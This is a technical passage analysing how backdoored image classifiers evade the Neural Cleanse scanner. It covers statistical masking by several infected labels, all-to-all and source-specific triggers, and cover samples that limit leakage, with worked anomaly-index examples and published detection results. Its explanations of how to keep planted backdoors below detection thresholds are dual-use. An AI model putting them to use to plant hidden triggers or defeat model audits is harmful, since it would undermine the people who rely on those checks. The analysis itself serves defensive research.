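The anomaly index works because a single small norm barely affects the median and the MAD. An attacker who plants several backdoors, each with its own trigger and target, creates several small norms. Together they can change the median and the MAD so much that none has a high index, which statisticians call masking. Label-wide inversion still works on such a model, because each trigger sends images of every other class to its target. The scanner fails in the next step, when it compares the norms.

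### How many infected labels the scanner can handle

Wang, Yao and colleagues planted several backdoors in each of four models and gave every target label a trigger with its own colour pattern. They then looked for the largest number of infected labels the outlier test could still detect.

| Model | Labels | Most infected labels detected | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 3 | 30.0% |
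| GTSRB | 43 | 8 | 18.6% |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 375 | 29.2% |
| PubFig | 65 | 24 | 36.9% |

Inversion still recovered the correct trigger for every infected label, and the reconstructions looked similar to the planted patterns. In GTSRB models with up to 13 infected labels, every infected label had a smaller norm than every clean one. A person could have seen two separate groups on a chart of the norms, even in models where the test found no outlier.

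These limits only matter if a model can hold that many backdoors. The MNIST, GTSRB and PubFig models could hold one for every label without becoming less accurate on clean images. On YouTube Face, the average attack success rate dropped noticeably once more than about 200 labels were infected. Getting past the scanner there takes more than 375 targets, so an attacker would have to accept less reliable triggers, which wasn't necessary on GTSRB.

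Targeting several labels is harder for an attacker who can poison only a little of the training data. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers*, gave every label its own patch trigger while poisoning 1% of the images. The average attack success rate was 94.7% on CIFAR-10 in their results table (84.4% in their text), 23.6% on GTSRB, and 0.23% on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

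Huang and colleagues attribute the drop to the number of classes, but it is probably also partly due to a shortage of poisoned images. With a fixed share of poisoned data, more classes means fewer poisoned images per trigger, about 50 on CIFAR-10, fewer than ten on GTSRB and five on Tiny ImageNet. The success rate of Huang and colleagues' own attack, which uses a different kind of trigger, rose by 51 percentage points on Tiny ImageNet when they poisoned 10% of the data instead of 1%. An attacker also doesn't need to infect all 43 GTSRB labels, since nine were enough to make detection unreliable.

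### A ten-label example

Suppose a clean ten-class model has these norms:

70, 76, 82, 86, 90, 94, 98, 102, 108, 114

The attacker infects one label after another, starting with the label that has the lowest norm. The infected labels get norms of 15, 14, 16, 13, 17 and 12, in that order. The table follows the first infected label.

| Infected labels | Median | MAD | Anomaly index of the first infected label |
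|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92 | 10 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 92 | 13 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 92 | 19 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 55.5 | 42 | 0.7 |
| 6 | 16.5 | 4 | 0.3 |

With up to four infected labels, the median stays at 92 because the attacker only replaces norms that were already below it, but the MAD grows. With ten labels, the MAD is the midpoint between the fifth and sixth smallest distances from the median. When four labels are infected, they have the four largest distances, so the fifth and sixth smallest belong to the two clean labels furthest from the median. The MAD then measures almost the full spread of the clean norms instead of the spread of the middle half.

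With five infected labels, the norms form two groups of equal size, and the median falls in the gap between them. Every label's norm is about 40 or more from the median, so none stands out.

With six backdoors, the median lies among the infected labels' norms. The four clean labels become the outliers, with anomaly indices between 14 and 16, but Neural Cleanse ignores them because their norms are above the median. It would therefore classify the model as clean. Without that rule, it would flag the model as backdoored but identify the four clean labels as the targets.

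An attacker can also make detection harder by targeting labels that are hard to reach in a clean model. Infecting the four labels with the highest norms instead of the lowest reduces the median to 73 and the index of the first infected label from 2.7 to 2.1.

Taking reciprocals, as UMD does, delays the failure in this example because it squeezes the large clean norms together, which keeps the MAD small compared with the gap between the clean and infected groups. With four infected labels, the first one's index is about 20. With five, it drops to 0.8, since reciprocals can't help once half the values are outliers.

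If the attacker infects all ten labels, their norms may differ by only a few pixels. The MAD is then tiny, so an unimportant difference can produce a high index. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026), which presents an attack on networks that communicate in discrete pulses, describes this instability in models where all the masks look alike. Its version of the test never lets the MAD fall below 5% of the median. This reduces accidental flags, but the test still can't detect that all the norms are suspiciously small, because it compares them only with one another.

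### Why the limit is well below half

Wang, Yao and colleagues chose the MAD because it is known to withstand several outliers. The median of a list stays within the range of the clean values as long as fewer than half of the values are contaminated, and the MAD has a similar guarantee. This keeps both statistics from becoming arbitrarily wrong, but the anomaly index depends on their exact values, which can change long before half the labels are infected.

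Let ε be the infected share of all labels, and suppose every infected norm is smaller than every clean one. Half of all norms lie below the median. The infected labels supply a share ε of the total, so the clean labels must supply the remaining ½ − ε. Clean labels make up 1 − ε of the total, so the median lies at this quantile of the clean norms:

(½ − ε) / (1 − ε)

With eight of 43 labels infected, ε is 0.186, so the median norm across all labels is at the 0.386 quantile of the clean norms, closer to the infected norms than the clean median is.

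The MAD is the distance from the median that includes half of all labels. As long as the infected norms are further away than that, it has to include this share of the clean labels:

1 / (2(1 − ε))

With eight target labels out of 43, this is 61% instead of the usual 50%, so the MAD is larger. The anomaly index falls because the MAD is its denominator and its numerator also shrinks.

To see how much the index falls, suppose the clean norms follow a normal distribution and measure everything in their standard deviations. With one infected label out of 43, an index of 3 corresponds to a norm 3.12 standard deviations below the clean mean. With eight such labels, the median is 0.29 below the clean mean and the MAD is 0.904. Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 gives 1.34, so the index is:

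(3.12 − 0.29) / 1.34 = 2.1

A ninth infected label brings it down to 1.97, just below the threshold. The next table repeats the calculation for other numbers of infected labels. It also includes a model that starts at 3.65, the index of the infected GTSRB model that comes with the Neural Cleanse code.

| Infected labels out of 43 | Index if it starts at 3.00 | Index if it starts at 3.65 |
|---|---|---|
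| 1 | 3.00 | 3.65 |
| 4 | 2.64 | 3.23 |
| 8 | 2.11 | 2.61 |
| 9 | 1.97 | 2.44 |
| 11 | 1.67 | 2.09 |
| 12 | 1.52 | 1.91 |

The first column of results reproduces the measured limit of eight labels, but that match depends on the starting index. A model that starts at 3.65 would pass as clean only if at least twelve labels were infected.

YouTube Face offers a better check because its starting index, with one infected label, is known to be 3.91. From that value, the same calculation predicts that the scanner should fail when about 28% of the labels, or around 356, are infected. The measured limit was 375. The agreement may be partly luck, since the norms in the clean version of that model clearly didn't follow a normal distribution. For PubFig, the calculation matches the measured limit of 24 labels only if the starting index was about 5.6.

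If a defender raises the threshold to avoid false alarms, an attacker needs fewer infected labels to hide all the backdoors. At the adjusted threshold of 3.04 for 43 labels, a model that starts at 3.65 would escape detection with six infected labels instead of twelve.

Smaller triggers don't solve the problem either, because a norm can't be less than zero. If the clean norms of the released GTSRB model are normally distributed, then with 15 infected labels, about 35% of the total, even a norm of zero would have an index of only 1.9. In such a model, the scanner would fail well before the number of infected labels reached the theoretical limit of half the total.

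### Index readings for later attacks

Later papers on attacks with several targets also report low anomaly indices, but masking isn't always the reason. *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* tests a CIFAR-10 model with three infected labels. Its highest index was 1.65, compared with 1.32 for a clean model, so Neural Cleanse classified both as clean.

Three infected labels out of ten shouldn't be enough to cause this on their own. In the ten-label example, the index was still 4.0 with three infected labels, and Wang, Yao and colleagues detected three on MNIST. The attack paper also tests a version with only one target label, so no other infected labels can mask it. The highest index for that version was 0.81, lower than for the clean model. The attack's invisible triggers probably account for much of the failure, since inversion searches for a small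 visible patch or a pattern with a small mask.

On ten classes from TinyImageNet, Neural Cleanse did flag the model with three target labels. It correctly flagged labels 0 and 2, missed label 1 and wrongly flagged label 7. The reconstructed triggers for labels 0 and 2 looked nothing like the planted ones. The paper counts this as a success for the attacker, who can still use label 1. That is reasonable if the user repairs only the flagged labels, but a user who only wanted to know whether to reject the model would have got the right answer.

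*M-to-N Backdoor Paradigm* reports average indices below 2 for its attack when each target has one trigger. With four targets, the attack had the lowest index of all the attacks compared. However, its triggers change from image to image, which the paper argues prevents a defender from reconstructing them. The paper also reports that two single-target attacks, Input-Aware and WaNet, evade Neural Cleanse, so an attack doesn't need several targets to have a low index.

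The experiments by Wang, Yao and colleagues are much better evidence of masking, because inversion recovered the planted triggers and only the outlier test failed. By contrast, Wang, Tian and colleagues found that in an all-to-all backdoor the norms were similar for all labels, which makes them uninformative.

### Ranking, inspecting and patching the labels

When inversion works, a defender can use its results without the outlier test, for example by ranking the labels by norm. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), which still uses Neural Cleanse as a baseline, ranks labels by average mask value and treats the smallest as the most suspicious. It computes a score from the MAD, but outlier masking doesn't affect the ranking, because subtracting the same median from every value and dividing by the same MAD keeps the order the same. It is hard to know how many labels to flag, because a clean model also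 has a label with the smallest mask.

Wang, Yao and colleagues suggest that a cautious defender could inspect the reconstructed triggers. A compact coloured square in the corner of a traffic sign would be suspicious whatever its anomaly index. Inspecting 43 reconstructions is easy, but inspecting 1,283 would be tedious. Inspection also works best when the reconstruction resembles something an attacker would plant. The reconstructions from the Trojan models and from the TinyImageNet model with three targets did not.

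The other option is to repair every label without deciding which ones are infected. Wang, Yao and colleagues call their method unlearning. They take 10% of the original training images, paste the reconstructed trigger onto a fifth of them, and keep the correct labels. They train the model on this sample once, so that it learns to classify images correctly despite the trigger. In the six models with a single infected label, this reduced the attack success rate of the planted trigger to 6.7% or less.

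The reconstructed triggers were essential for the four *BadNets*-style models. When Wang, Yao and colleagues retrained these models on clean images alone, the attack success rate stayed above 93%. Retraining with the planted trigger worked only slightly better than retraining with the reconstructed one, so the reconstruction did not need to be exact.

They then infected all 43 labels of a GTSRB model and patched every label with its reconstructed trigger. The average attack success rate fell to 2.83%, and patching every label worked similarly well on the other models. This is a strong result for a model on which the outlier test is useless. But the average could hide an exception, since it would be only 2.3% if one trigger still worked every time and the other 42 never worked.

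Patching every label also has costs:

- The defender has to run the full search for every label, so the shortcut for models with many labels doesn't help.
- Unlearning needs more clean images than some defenders have. A tenth of the GTSRB training set is about 3,500 images, or 82 per class on average, while Xiang and colleagues assume 10 or 20 per class. For PubFig, which has few images, Wang, Yao and colleagues used the whole training set.
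- The model may become less accurate. Patching a single label on GTSRB reduced accuracy from 96.5% to 92.9%, although accuracy rose in four of the other five models.

Patching also doesn't reveal whether anyone attacked the model. That may not matter to a user who only wants to keep using the model, but a user deciding whether to trust the supplier still needs a detection method.

### Comparing each label with a clean model

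Guo, Wang and Liu (2020), in *PoisHygiene*, avoid masking by testing each label separately. Their method compares the suspect model with a clean reference model for the same task and looks for images on which the two disagree. It doesn't try to reconstruct the smallest trigger. For a label t, it works as follows:

1. Start with an image of random noise, and adjust it until the suspect model gives label t a probability of at most about 5%.
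2. Adjust the image again to minimise ℓ(suspect) − λ·ℓ(reference), where each ℓ is a model's cross-entropy for label t. This makes the suspect model more confident in t and the reference model less so.
3. Count the attempt as successful if the suspect model gives t a probability of at least about 82% while the reference model's cross-entropy is at least half of its maximum.

Guo and colleagues repeat this with 100 random images and flag the label if more than half the attempts succeed. Two clean models should mostly agree on what a class looks like, so it is hard to find an image that one confidently assigns to t and the other firmly rejects. A backdoor makes such images easier to find, because the reference model never learned the trigger.

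The method tests each label without using the results for the others, so one infected label can't mask another. On GTSRB models with 12 or more infected labels, Neural Cleanse flagged none of them. Guo and colleagues report a much higher detection rate for their method and no false positives. A later detector by Xiang, Miller and Kesidis also tests each label separately, but doesn't need a reference model.

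The comparison with Neural Cleanse isn't quite fair, because PoisHygiene needs a clean reference model, and a defender who has one could simply use it instead of the suspect model. Guo and colleagues' partial answer is that the reference model can be much less accurate than the suspect one. A reference model with 76% accuracy was good enough on GTSRB, where the best models reach 98%, so few users would want to replace a good classifier with it. But to train such a model from scratch, they needed about 30% of the dataset, more than 10,000 labelled images that the defender has to trust.

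The method was also less reliable on CIFAR-10. With one reference model of the same architecture as the suspect, the false positive rate was 40%. In a separate test with reference models of other architectures, it was 70%. Clean models for this harder task differ more from one another, and the method wrongly flags some of these differences as backdoors.

Guo and colleagues reduced the false positive rate to 10% by using four or five reference models together, requiring an image to disagree with all of them. With six or more, the share of successful attempts on infected labels could fall below half, so the method would miss those labels. They found this narrow range by testing models whose infected labels they already knew, which a defender with a new task would not have.

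An attacker who knows the reference models can also design a backdoor to evade the test. Guo and colleagues tested this with triggers that the reference models already associated with the target label, which leaves little disagreement to find. The share of successful attempts on infected labels dropped to between 19% and 33% on MNIST, GTSRB and Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, and to between 5% and 7% on CIFAR-10, all below the 50% needed for a flag. Guo and colleagues consider the attack impractical because the triggers were large and obvious. Someone looking at the images would notice them, but many classifiers run without anyone checking their inputs.

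## One trigger whose target depends on the source class

An all-to-all backdoor has one trigger, and the label it produces depends on the true class of the picture. No label has a small trigger that works on every other class, so label-wide inversion fails to recover the backdoor's trigger. The search still returns a trigger norm for each label, but these norms contain little information about the backdoor. This differs from a model with several separate triggers, where inversion recovers each trigger and only the comparison of norms fails.

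### What the planted trigger does for one label

In the ten-class sign classifier with the cyclic mapping, the trigger moves each class up by one. To test label 4, the scanner takes clean images of the other nine classes and looks for the smallest pattern that sends at least 99% of them to label 4.

The attacker's trigger sends only images of class 3 to label 4. It sends images of class 5 to label 6 and images of class 8 to label 9. With equal numbers of images in each class, even a perfectly reliable trigger sends only one image in nine, or 11%, to label 4. In Xiang and colleagues' all-to-all attacks on CIFAR-10 with a small patch, the average attack success rate was 91.4%, which would reduce that share to about 10%.

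The search starts with no penalty on size, so it first finds a pattern that sends nearly every image to label 4, then shrinks that pattern for as long as it keeps working. The search therefore can't return a pattern that works on 11% of the images when a larger one works on 99%.

The planted trigger isn't much use as a partial solution either. Suppose the model gives label 4 a probability of 99% for triggered images of class 3 and 0.1% for all other images from the nine non-target classes. The average cross-entropy for label 4 across those nine classes is then 6.9 without the trigger and 6.1 with it. A pattern that worked equally well on all nine classes would reduce it to 0.01.

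### The eight classes left over

Observation 1 implies that the change that sends class 3 to label 4 is no larger than the trigger. This limit doesn't apply to the other eight classes, so the search has to move them by ordinary perturbation, much as it would in a clean model.

A pattern that moves all nine classes to label t must also move the hardest of them, so:

δ(all→t) ≥ the largest δ(i→t) for any other class i

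The 99% rule relaxes this only slightly. With nine classes of equal size, 1% of all images is 9% of one class, so the pattern still has to work on at least 91% of every class. The backdoor shrinks the change needed for one of the nine classes, which matters only if that class was the hardest to move.

As a rough illustration, suppose that in a clean model the changes needed for the nine classes are random values between 0 and 100. The largest averages 90. If the backdoor makes one class easy, the largest of the other eight averages 88.9, about 1% lower. With 43 classes, the decrease is less than 0.1%.

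These figures are minimum sizes, and a real label-wide trigger is probably larger because one pattern has to work on very different images. The calculation still shows why making one class easy to move has so little effect on a search that has to move all of them.

### When all the norms fall together

Even if an all-to-all backdoor reduced the norms a lot, the anomaly index might not change. Every label is the target of exactly one source class, so the backdoor should affect all the labels about equally. If every norm falls by 20, the median also falls by 20 and the distances from it stay the same. If every norm halves, the median and the MAD halve too, and the index is unchanged.

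The clean ten-class model in the previous section had norms from 70 to 114, with a median of 92 and a MAD of 10. The lowest norm had an anomaly index of 22 / 14.8, or 1.5. If all ten norms were divided by ten, replacing about 7 to 11 pixels would be enough to reach any label. That would be alarming in a traffic-sign classifier, but the lowest norm would still have an index of 1.5 and the model would pass.

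With masking, a person looking at a chart of the norms may still see two groups, but an all-to-all model has no clean labels to form the second group. Ranking the labels by norm doesn't help either, since the label with the smallest norm is no more infected than the others. The defender could tell that all the norms had fallen by comparing them with those of a clean model for the same task, but doesn't have such a model.

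The symmetry isn't exact, so a label could stand out by luck. If class 3 happened to be by far the hardest class to move to label 4, the backdoor would reduce label 4's norm more than the other labels' norms, but nothing about the attack makes this likely.

Wang, Yao and colleagues define a backdoor as something that sends arbitrary inputs to the same target label, which excludes all-to-all attacks. Their assumption that a cautious attacker infects few labels is also doubtful when a single trigger's target depends on the source class. Spreading the source classes over more targets makes each target harder for the scanner to find, so an attacker who wants to avoid detection has a reason to infect more labels.

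Patching every label, which worked for 43 separate triggers, is also less promising for an all-to-all model. The reconstructions are mostly ordinary perturbations, and there is no obvious reason that training the model to ignore them would remove the attacker's trigger.

### Fewer targets with more source classes

An all-to-X backdoor can send several source classes to the same label. Each class the trigger sends there leaves one fewer for ordinary perturbation to move. The table continues the illustration with random values between 0 and 100. In the first four rows, the last column gives the average size of the change needed for the hardest remaining class.

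| Source classes the trigger sends to the label | Share of the other classes | Classes left over | Minimum norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean label) | 0% | 9 | 90 |
| 1 | 11% | 8 | 89 |
| 5 | 56% | 4 | 80 |
| 8 | 89% | 1 | 50 |
| 9 | 100% | 0 | At most the size of the planted trigger |

With two equal groups of source classes, the trigger works on more than half the images for each target, yet the minimum norm falls by only 11%. In the GTSRB model released with Neural Cleanse, one unit of the anomaly index corresponds to about 21% of the median norm, so an 11% decrease would add only about half a unit. A label with eight source classes would have a norm 44% lower, or about two units of the index, and might just stand out.

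The number of source classes sent to each target therefore matters more than the number of targets. Suppose an attacker's trigger sends classes 1 to 9 to label 0, and class 0 to label 5. Label 0 still receives all the other classes, as in an all-to-one attack, so the original argument applies to it. Neural Cleanse should find label 0, though probably not label 5. If the attacker divides the classes evenly between the two labels, Neural Cleanse may find neither.

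### Neural Cleanse on 280 backdoored models

Xiang and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse on 280 backdoored models and 30 clean ones, with ten clean models for each of three datasets. For most types of attack, they trained 20 models per dataset. In ten of these, the trigger was a small square patch with random colours in a random position. In the other ten, it was an X made by slightly brightening the pixels on both diagonals of the image. All the attacks had success rates of at least 78%. Neural Cleanse used 20 clean images per class and the usual threshold of 2.

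The table gives the share of models that Neural Cleanse flagged. "5 to 5" means five source classes and five targets, paired at random. The all-to-all attacks also mapped classes at random instead of cyclically, but each label still had a single source class.

| Models | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | GTSRB (43 classes) | Imagenette (10 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| All-to-one | 55% | 85% | 85% |
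| Fewest pairs | 20% (2 to 2) | 30% (20 to 20) | 30% (3 to 3) |
| More pairs | 20% (5 to 5) | 25% (30 to 30) | 15% (5 to 5) |
| Nearly all classes | 30% (8 to 8) | 35% (40 to 40) | 5% (8 to 8) |
| All-to-all | 30% | 35% | 15% |

The last two Imagenette figures need some caution. Xiang and colleagues left the patch trigger out of them because most of those attacks failed. That leaves ten models for each figure, but 5% and 15% of ten aren't whole numbers.

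On CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse flagged clean models more often than models with several targets. Flagging 40% of the models at random would have caught more of these backdoors. If half of all models had such a backdoor, a flag would reduce the probability that a model had one from 50% to 38%.

Neural Cleanse flagged four of the ten clean models and 20 of the 80 models with several targets. The flag rate was higher among clean models, but the numbers are too small to show that a flag is evidence of a clean model. If flags had nothing to do with backdoors, at least four of the 24 would still fall on clean models about a quarter of the time, so the results are consistent with a scanner that gives no information about these attacks.

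Neural Cleanse also did poorly on CIFAR-10 against all-to-one attacks, the kind it was designed to detect. It caught 11 of 20 models, a rate not much higher than its false alarm rate. Because the scanner barely worked before the mapping changed, the CIFAR-10 results can't show how much the change hurt detection.

The results on GTSRB and Imagenette are better evidence. Neural Cleanse flagged 17 of 20 all-to-one models on each dataset, so it must have flagged at least seven of the ten with the faint X. On GTSRB, with the same two kinds of trigger but several targets, it flagged between five and seven of 20 models.

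The GTSRB detection rates of 25% to 35% are higher than the false alarm rate of 10%, so a flag may be evidence of a backdoor there. If these rates are accurate and half of all models have a backdoor with several targets, a flag raises the probability of infection from 50% to 76%, while a pass lowers it only to 43%. However, the false alarm rate is uncertain because it comes from one flagged model out of ten. If the true rate were 31%, the same as the average detection rate for these attacks, a flag would be uninformative, but ten clean models would still produce at most one flag about 13% of the time.

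The attacks with few pairs help separate the inversion failure from masking. In the Imagenette models with three pairs, seven of the ten labels were clean, yet detection fell from 85% to 30%. Neural Cleanse could handle three infected labels out of ten on MNIST when each had its own trigger. The main difference is that the Imagenette trigger was meant to send only one of the other nine classes to each target. The datasets and networks also differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the drop in detection fits a failure in the inversion much better than one in the outlier test.

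### How much of the attack survived

Wang, Tian and colleagues measured how often the attack still worked after Neural Cleanse scanned the model and tried to repair it. They used CIFAR-10, with a white square of 3 by 3 pixels as the trigger, and ran five trials per setting. The ten-target attack used the cyclic mapping, and the attacks with two, five and eight targets used random mappings. The results below are for models with 5% of the training data poisoned. The number after ± is the standard deviation across trials.

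| Targets | Attack success without a defence | Attack success after Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.4% ± 0.1 | 6.0% ± 9.2 |
| 2 | 89.2% ± 1.5 | 90.3% ± 0.6 |
| 5 | 87.6% ± 1.2 | 86.0% ± 2.2 |
| 8 | 87.4% ± 0.6 | 87.8% ± 0.5 |
| 10 | 86.7% ± 0.5 | 86.4% ± 1.5 |

Neural Cleanse removed most of the all-to-one backdoor but had practically no effect once there were two targets. Adding targets beyond two hardly changed the result.

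A single target's trigger norm stood out clearly, but with more than one target Wang, Tian and colleagues found similar norms for all the labels, so Neural Cleanse classified the models as clean. With two targets, the norms of those two labels evidently didn't fall far enough to stand out. Symmetry can't explain this case, because the other eight labels were uninfected.

The results were much less consistent when the attacker poisoned less data. The next table gives the attack success rate after Neural Cleanse at three lower poisoning rates, again for the random and cyclic mappings.

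| Targets | 0.2% poisoned | 0.4% poisoned | 0.6% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34.8% ± 31.5 | 45.4% ± 35.9 | 30.3% ± 29.9 |
| 5 | 32.0% ± 25.5 | 60.6% ± 25.3 | 70.4% ± 16.8 |
| 8 | 44.7% ± 8.7 | 67.6% ± 10.8 | 73.8% ± 6.7 |
| 10 | 40.9% ± 5.3 | 43.4% ± 21.7 | 68.1% ± 10.8 |

With two targets, the standard deviation is about as large as the average. Wang, Tian and colleagues say this happens because some defences occasionally succeed, but Neural Cleanse seems to succeed more often than that. With 0.5% of the data poisoned and no defence, the two-target attack worked 81.7% of the time. With 0.6% poisoned, the five results for Neural Cleanse add up to only about 152 percentage points, so at most one of the five models can have kept a success rate near 82%, and the scan and repair must have weakened the attack in at least four.

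This doesn't show that Neural Cleanse found the right labels. It may have flagged a clean label, and the retraining that followed may have weakened a backdoor the model had learned from few examples. The random mappings may also have been uneven in some trials, leaving one label with enough source classes to stand out. Neither explanation accounts for the consistent failure at 5%, unless those mappings happened to be more even. The study doesn't report which labels Neural Cleanse flagged in each trial, so the reason remains unclear.

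The evidence that two targets are enough to defeat Neural Cleanse is therefore strong for heavily poisoned models but weak for lightly poisoned ones. With ten targets, the attack survived more often even at low poisoning rates. At 0.2%, for example, its success rate was 40.9% after Neural Cleanse, compared with 43.8% without a defence.

A separate test suggests that having many targets isn't enough to defeat a defence. Wang, Tian and colleagues compared all-to-X and separate-trigger attacks using IBD, a defence that looks for poisoned images instead of inverting triggers. After the defence, the separate-trigger attacks had success rates below 40% with two, five, eight or ten targets. The all-to-X attacks, which use a single trigger, were below 40% only with two targets, and with ten their success rate was still 72.5%. IBD works so differently from Neural Cleanse that the comparison isn't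 evidence about inversion, but it does show that how an attack chooses its targets can matter as much as their number.

An all-to-all backdoor can sometimes be removed too. Fine-Pruning, which removes parts of the network that are barely active on clean images, reduced the ten-target attack's success rate from 86.7% to 5.8% on average. However, the success rate was still 79.3% with two targets, and the method needed 10,000 clean images, far more than the 20 per class in the tests by Xiang and colleagues.

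### Whether the difficulty of training makes these backdoors less important

This weakness of Neural Cleanse may matter little if attackers can't get source-dependent backdoors to work. The model needs poisoned examples for every source class. At a poisoning rate of 0.2%, an attacker can poison 100 of the 50,000 images in the CIFAR-10 training set. In an all-to-one attack, the model can learn its single rule from all 100, while an all-to-all attack leaves only about ten for each source class.

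At this rate, the all-to-one attack by Wang, Tian and colleagues worked twice as often as their ten-target attack, but the gap shrinks quickly as the attacker adds more images. The ten-target attack worked 75.9% of the time at 0.5%, or 250 images, and 86.7% of the time at 5%, about 11 percentage points below the all-to-one attack.

A model with an all-to-all backdoor has to recognise an image's true class to choose the target, so Xiang and colleagues expect the attack's success rate not to exceed the model's accuracy on clean images. When they increased the number of poisoned CIFAR-10 images from 1,500 to 10,000, the success rate rose but stayed below the clean accuracy of about 93%. This is only a mild limit for an attacker, because an all-to-all backdoor can still work most of the time in any classifier accurate enough to be useful.

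Whether an attacker can poison 5% of the data depends on how they get access. Someone who slips images into a public collection may manage only a small fraction. A supplier who trains the model can poison as much as they like, and Wang, Yao and colleagues designed Neural Cleanse partly for users who may have outsourced training to a malicious company. Poisoning more of the data also needn't noticeably lower accuracy on clean images. The all-to-all CIFAR-10 models trained by Xiang and colleagues averaged about 93.3% on clean images, compared with 93.5% for clean models, even though the poisoned images were equivalent to 6% of the training set.

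Even the weaker attacks could be dangerous. If a sticker can change the output of a car's sign classifier four times out of ten, the classifier has a serious fault. The attacker has less control over the target than with separate triggers, but may not need that control if they only want a face-recognition system to identify them as somebody else.

The objection is stronger for some tasks than for others. Most of Xiang and colleagues' patch attacks on Imagenette failed when they used eight or ten targets, even though poisoned images made up about a fifth of the training set in the ten-target attack. Wang, Tian and colleagues couldn't get the model to learn the backdoor on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, when they poisoned 0.5% of the data, whether the backdoor had 20, 100 or 200 targets. The attack did better when they poisoned more of the data. They didn't test Neural Cleanse on that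 dataset or on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, because scanning so many labels would have taken too much computing power.

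## Triggers that work only for certain source classes

A source-specific backdoor can hide a model's only infected label because that label's trigger norm is about as large as a clean label's. Label-wide inversion needs a trigger that moves inputs from all the other classes to the label, but the planted trigger has no effect on most of those classes, as in an all-to-all backdoor. The label can stay hidden even though all the others are clean, so that no second outlier masks it and the median and the MAD describe ordinary labels, as Neural Cleanse assumes.

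### How the norm depends on the source classes

Take label 0 in the ten-class sign classifier. Suppose that in a clean model, moving the nine other classes to label 0 takes changes of these sizes:

34, 41, 47, 52, 58, 65, 71, 80, 90

A pattern that moves all nine other classes to label 0 must have a norm of at least 90, and a real one would probably be larger. If the norm is exactly 90, label 0 is close to the median, because the other nine labels have norms of 70, 76, 82, 86, 94, 98, 102, 108 and 114.

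Suppose an attacker plants a trigger with a norm of 16 that sends some classes to label 0. The norm for label 0 is then the largest change needed among the classes the trigger doesn't affect. The table compares two attackers, one who starts with the classes that were easiest to move to label 0 and one who starts with the hardest.

| Source classes | Norm, easiest first | Anomaly index | Norm, hardest first | Anomaly index |
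|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 0.1 | 80 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 90 | 0.1 | 65 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 90 | 0.1 | 52 | 1.97 |
| 6 | 90 | 0.1 | 47 | 2.2 |
| 8 | 90 | 0.1 | 34 | 2.9 |
| 9 | 16 | 3.8 | 16 | 3.8 |

With one source class, the index stays far below the threshold of 2 whichever class the attacker picks. With eight, the result depends on which class the attacker leaves out. If that class was the hardest to move to the target label, the norm doesn't change at all, even though the trigger works on 89% of the images in the search.

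Excluding a few source classes from a trigger doesn't hide the backdoor in a model with many classes. The search accepts a trigger that works on 99% of images, and in the YouTube Face model the remaining 1% is about as many images as 12 of the 1,283 classes contain. Label-wide inversion could therefore recover a trigger that worked on everyone except ten people. On GTSRB, 1% is less than half of one class, so any trigger the search finds must work on at least some images from every class.

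### Leakage to classes the attacker did not choose

A trigger planted by poisoning images from only one class also works on other classes. Tang and colleagues tested this on GTSRB by poisoning images of a single class, without any cover samples (triggered images of other classes with correct labels). When they then put the trigger on images from all 43 classes, the model gave the target label to 54.6% of them, averaged over five runs. The share was 67.1% with ten times as many poisoned images from the same class, and 95.8% when that larger number of images came from ten classes.

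The model had apparently learned to assign the target label whenever the trigger was present, whatever else was in the picture. Tang and colleagues also pasted the trigger onto random images that didn't belong to any class, and the model gave at least 98.7% of these the target label.

*Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2019) calls this spillover "collateral damage". *L-RED* (2020), which presents a faster detector for faint triggers, defines the term more exactly. A class that is neither a source nor the target suffers collateral damage if the trigger makes the model label its images as the target significantly more often than the model confuses the two classes on clean images. The comparison is necessary because a model may confuse two similar classes without any trigger.

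*L-RED* gives much the same explanation as Tang and colleagues, that the model may learn the trigger independently of the source class. The damage can also vary among non-source classes. In a group of ten classifiers with class 1 as the source, it was greater for classes 3 and 9 than for the others.

Leakage helps the defender, because a trigger that also works on other classes is closer to the kind that label-wide inversion searches for. Tang and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on five models with different amounts of leakage, and the target's norm fell as the trigger affected more images. Once the trigger affected 50% of all images, the norm was below the first quartile of the clean labels' norms. They call the target an outlier at that point, but a quarter of the clean labels also fall below the first quartile, so being below it doesn't guarantee an anomaly index above 2. The experiment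 therefore doesn't show how much leakage Neural Cleanse needs to detect the target.

The ten-class example may understate the effect of leakage, because it assumes that the trigger moves every image of a source class and no image of any other. A leaking trigger can move some images in every class to the target label and may bring the rest closer to it. The search could then start from the planted trigger and enlarge it a little, which wouldn't work if the trigger had no effect on some classes.

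Cover samples remove most of the leakage. In Tang and colleagues' tests, a small set reduced the attack success rate outside the source class to 12.1%, and a larger set reduced it to 4.7%. With either set, the trigger still worked on 97% to 98% of source-class images. Accuracy on clean images was between 96.0% and 96.9% across the tests, compared with 96.4% for an uninfected model.

### Neural Cleanse on 1,376 source-specific models

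Tang and colleagues then measured how well Neural Cleanse detects these backdoors. They targeted each of the 43 GTSRB labels with 32 triggers (four patterns in eight positions), which gave 1,376 infected models. Each model had one source class, one target label, and cover samples from two other classes. They scanned all the models with the released Neural Cleanse code at the usual threshold of 2.

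| | Target labels | Clean labels |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly index above 2 | 89 | 3,096 |
| Anomaly index of 2 or less | 1,287 | 54,696 |
| Share above 2 | 6.5% | 5.4% |

Neural Cleanse found 89 of the 1,376 targets. Flagging the same number of labels at random would have found about 74. Only 2.8% of the labels it flagged were targets, compared with 2.3% (one in 43) of all labels.

These figures count labels, so they don't show how many models would have passed as clean. The scanner flagged 2.3 labels per model on average, so it may well have classified many models as infected, but mostly because it flagged clean labels. A user who tried to repair the flagged labels would nearly always have repaired the wrong ones.

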